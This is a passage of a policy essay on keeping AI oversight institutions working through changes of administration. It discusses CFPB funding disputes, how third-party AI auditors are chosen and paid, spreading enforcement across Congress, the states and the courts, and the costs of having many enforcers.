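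The money kept the bureau open but did not make it do its job. Jackson noted that many employees had been on administrative leave throughout the case. By June 2026 Vought had a revised plan to dismiss two-thirds of the staff, and the full D.C. Circuit kept the dismissals on hold while Jackson reconsidered her order, according to American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*. Vought has since left the bureau.

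Mick Mulvaney had already declined to request money during Trump's first term, so Congress had some warning of this weakness. A statute could avoid it by setting the amount with a formula and making the transfer automatic. A director could still leave the money unspent, but could not claim there was none. Automatic funding also removes a check on a wasteful or overzealous agency, because legislators would have to pass a new law to cut its budget.

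### Who chooses the auditor and who acts on the report

Independent audits, which Illinois will require of large AI developers from 2028, let outsiders do some of the work of government inspectors. Their value depends heavily on who appoints and pays the auditor, because an auditor whom the company can replace next year has a reason to be lenient.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different way of choosing and paying auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true figure. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund. Other staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors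 earned more. Auditors working under these rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also dealt with smoke and waste water, which can be measured again to expose a false reading. But two honest AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so a lenient audit is much harder to prove.

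When a law stops a company from choosing its own auditor, an official usually chooses instead. Gujarat's pollution regulator took part in the experiment willingly. An unwilling regulator could have assigned the worst auditors or stopped repeating the measurements. The federal FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because the Commerce Department would license the verification organisations. An industry-funded body could assign auditors instead, but developers would then have influence over it. The 26 state attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September 2026 wanted the people who run AI safety bodies to be independent of commercial incentives, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The people running these bodies would also need protection from political pressure.

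An unfavorable audit also has little effect unless someone who reads it can act on it. In corporate finance, lenders and shareholders may withdraw their money when an auditor refuses to approve the accounts, even if no regulator reacts. An AI developer's customers and insurers might respond similarly to a published safety audit, but not to a confidential one. Publishing the full audit could expose security weaknesses or trade secrets, so legislators would have to settle for a summary. They could also set consequences that take effect without an official's action, such as requiring a developer to delay a release until the auditor confirms that it has corrected a serious failure. That would give a private auditor great power over the company, so the company would need a quick way to appeal.

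### Spreading authority and its costs

Asterisk's essay argues that AI policy has relied too much on the executive. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than a week into the next administration. The essay proposes spreading authority and technical knowledge among Congress, the states and the courts. It borrows the engineering idea of graceful degradation, in which a system can still function after part of it fails, as an aircraft can still land after losing an engine.

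Congress would again have its own technical advisers. From 1972 to 1995 its Office of Technology Assessment analysed scientific questions for both parties, and Republican and Democratic senators have since sponsored a bill to revive it. Most state attorneys general lack staff who can evaluate an AI model. A federally funded network would help them, along with state regulators and courts.

The network is the more useful idea, because California's attorney general has had to build technical capacity from very little. But the essay proposes basing it at the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now dismiss and which has argued that federal law overrides some state AI laws. A hostile commission could withhold its specialists from the states. Several states could avoid this by funding a shared team. The president would be less able to interfere with Congress's own advisers,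 but Congress could still cut off their funding, as it did when it closed the old office.

The essay accepts that divided authority can slow an administration with good policies. Deadlines, audits and lawsuits take up staff time whoever is president, and a regulator that wants to replace an outdated AI test may have to wait for a court or a dozen states. AI models change every few months, so that delay could leave people exposed to new dangers. The problem is smaller if the other authorities can only enforce existing duties and do not have to approve new ones.

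More enforcers also make more mistakes. If three attorneys general each had a one in ten chance of suing over a harmless practice, the chance that at least one of them would do so is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

With fifty, it would be more than 99 percent. This is the reverse of the earlier calculation, in which having three states made it more likely that someone would be willing to act. Dickinson would see it as a reason to rely on general law and the courts, although fifty attorneys general can misuse general law too. The trade-off is most attractive where a missed violation could be catastrophic and a mistaken lawsuit would cost a large company some legal fees, and much less attractive where one court order could take a useful product away from everyone.

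Detailed safeguards can even help the officials they are meant to restrain. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models governments that use AI to make administrative decisions and need fixed, reviewable criteria to keep those decisions lawful. A later government inherits the criteria and can learn exactly which decisions will pass review. In his model, clear procedures at first deter open violations, but after that, making them more uniform can increase the risk of abuse that stays within the rules. He says that other kinds of standardised procedures can be exploited in the same way. For example, a hostile department can learn from the 180-day limit how quickly it must refuse. Peterson's result is theoretical, and he does not recommend giving up written procedures.

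These devices also weaken electoral control, because voters cannot dismiss a private plaintiff, an auditor or a federal judge. This objection is strongest for choices that the legislature left open, such as which industries to inspect first. It is weaker for deadlines and bans that elected representatives wrote into the law, because a later majority can repeal them. Congress never abolished the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but in 2025 it cut the ceiling on the bureau's funding from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 percent. Both chambers passed that cut in a public vote, whereas Vought tried to reduce the funding to nothing by declining to request any.
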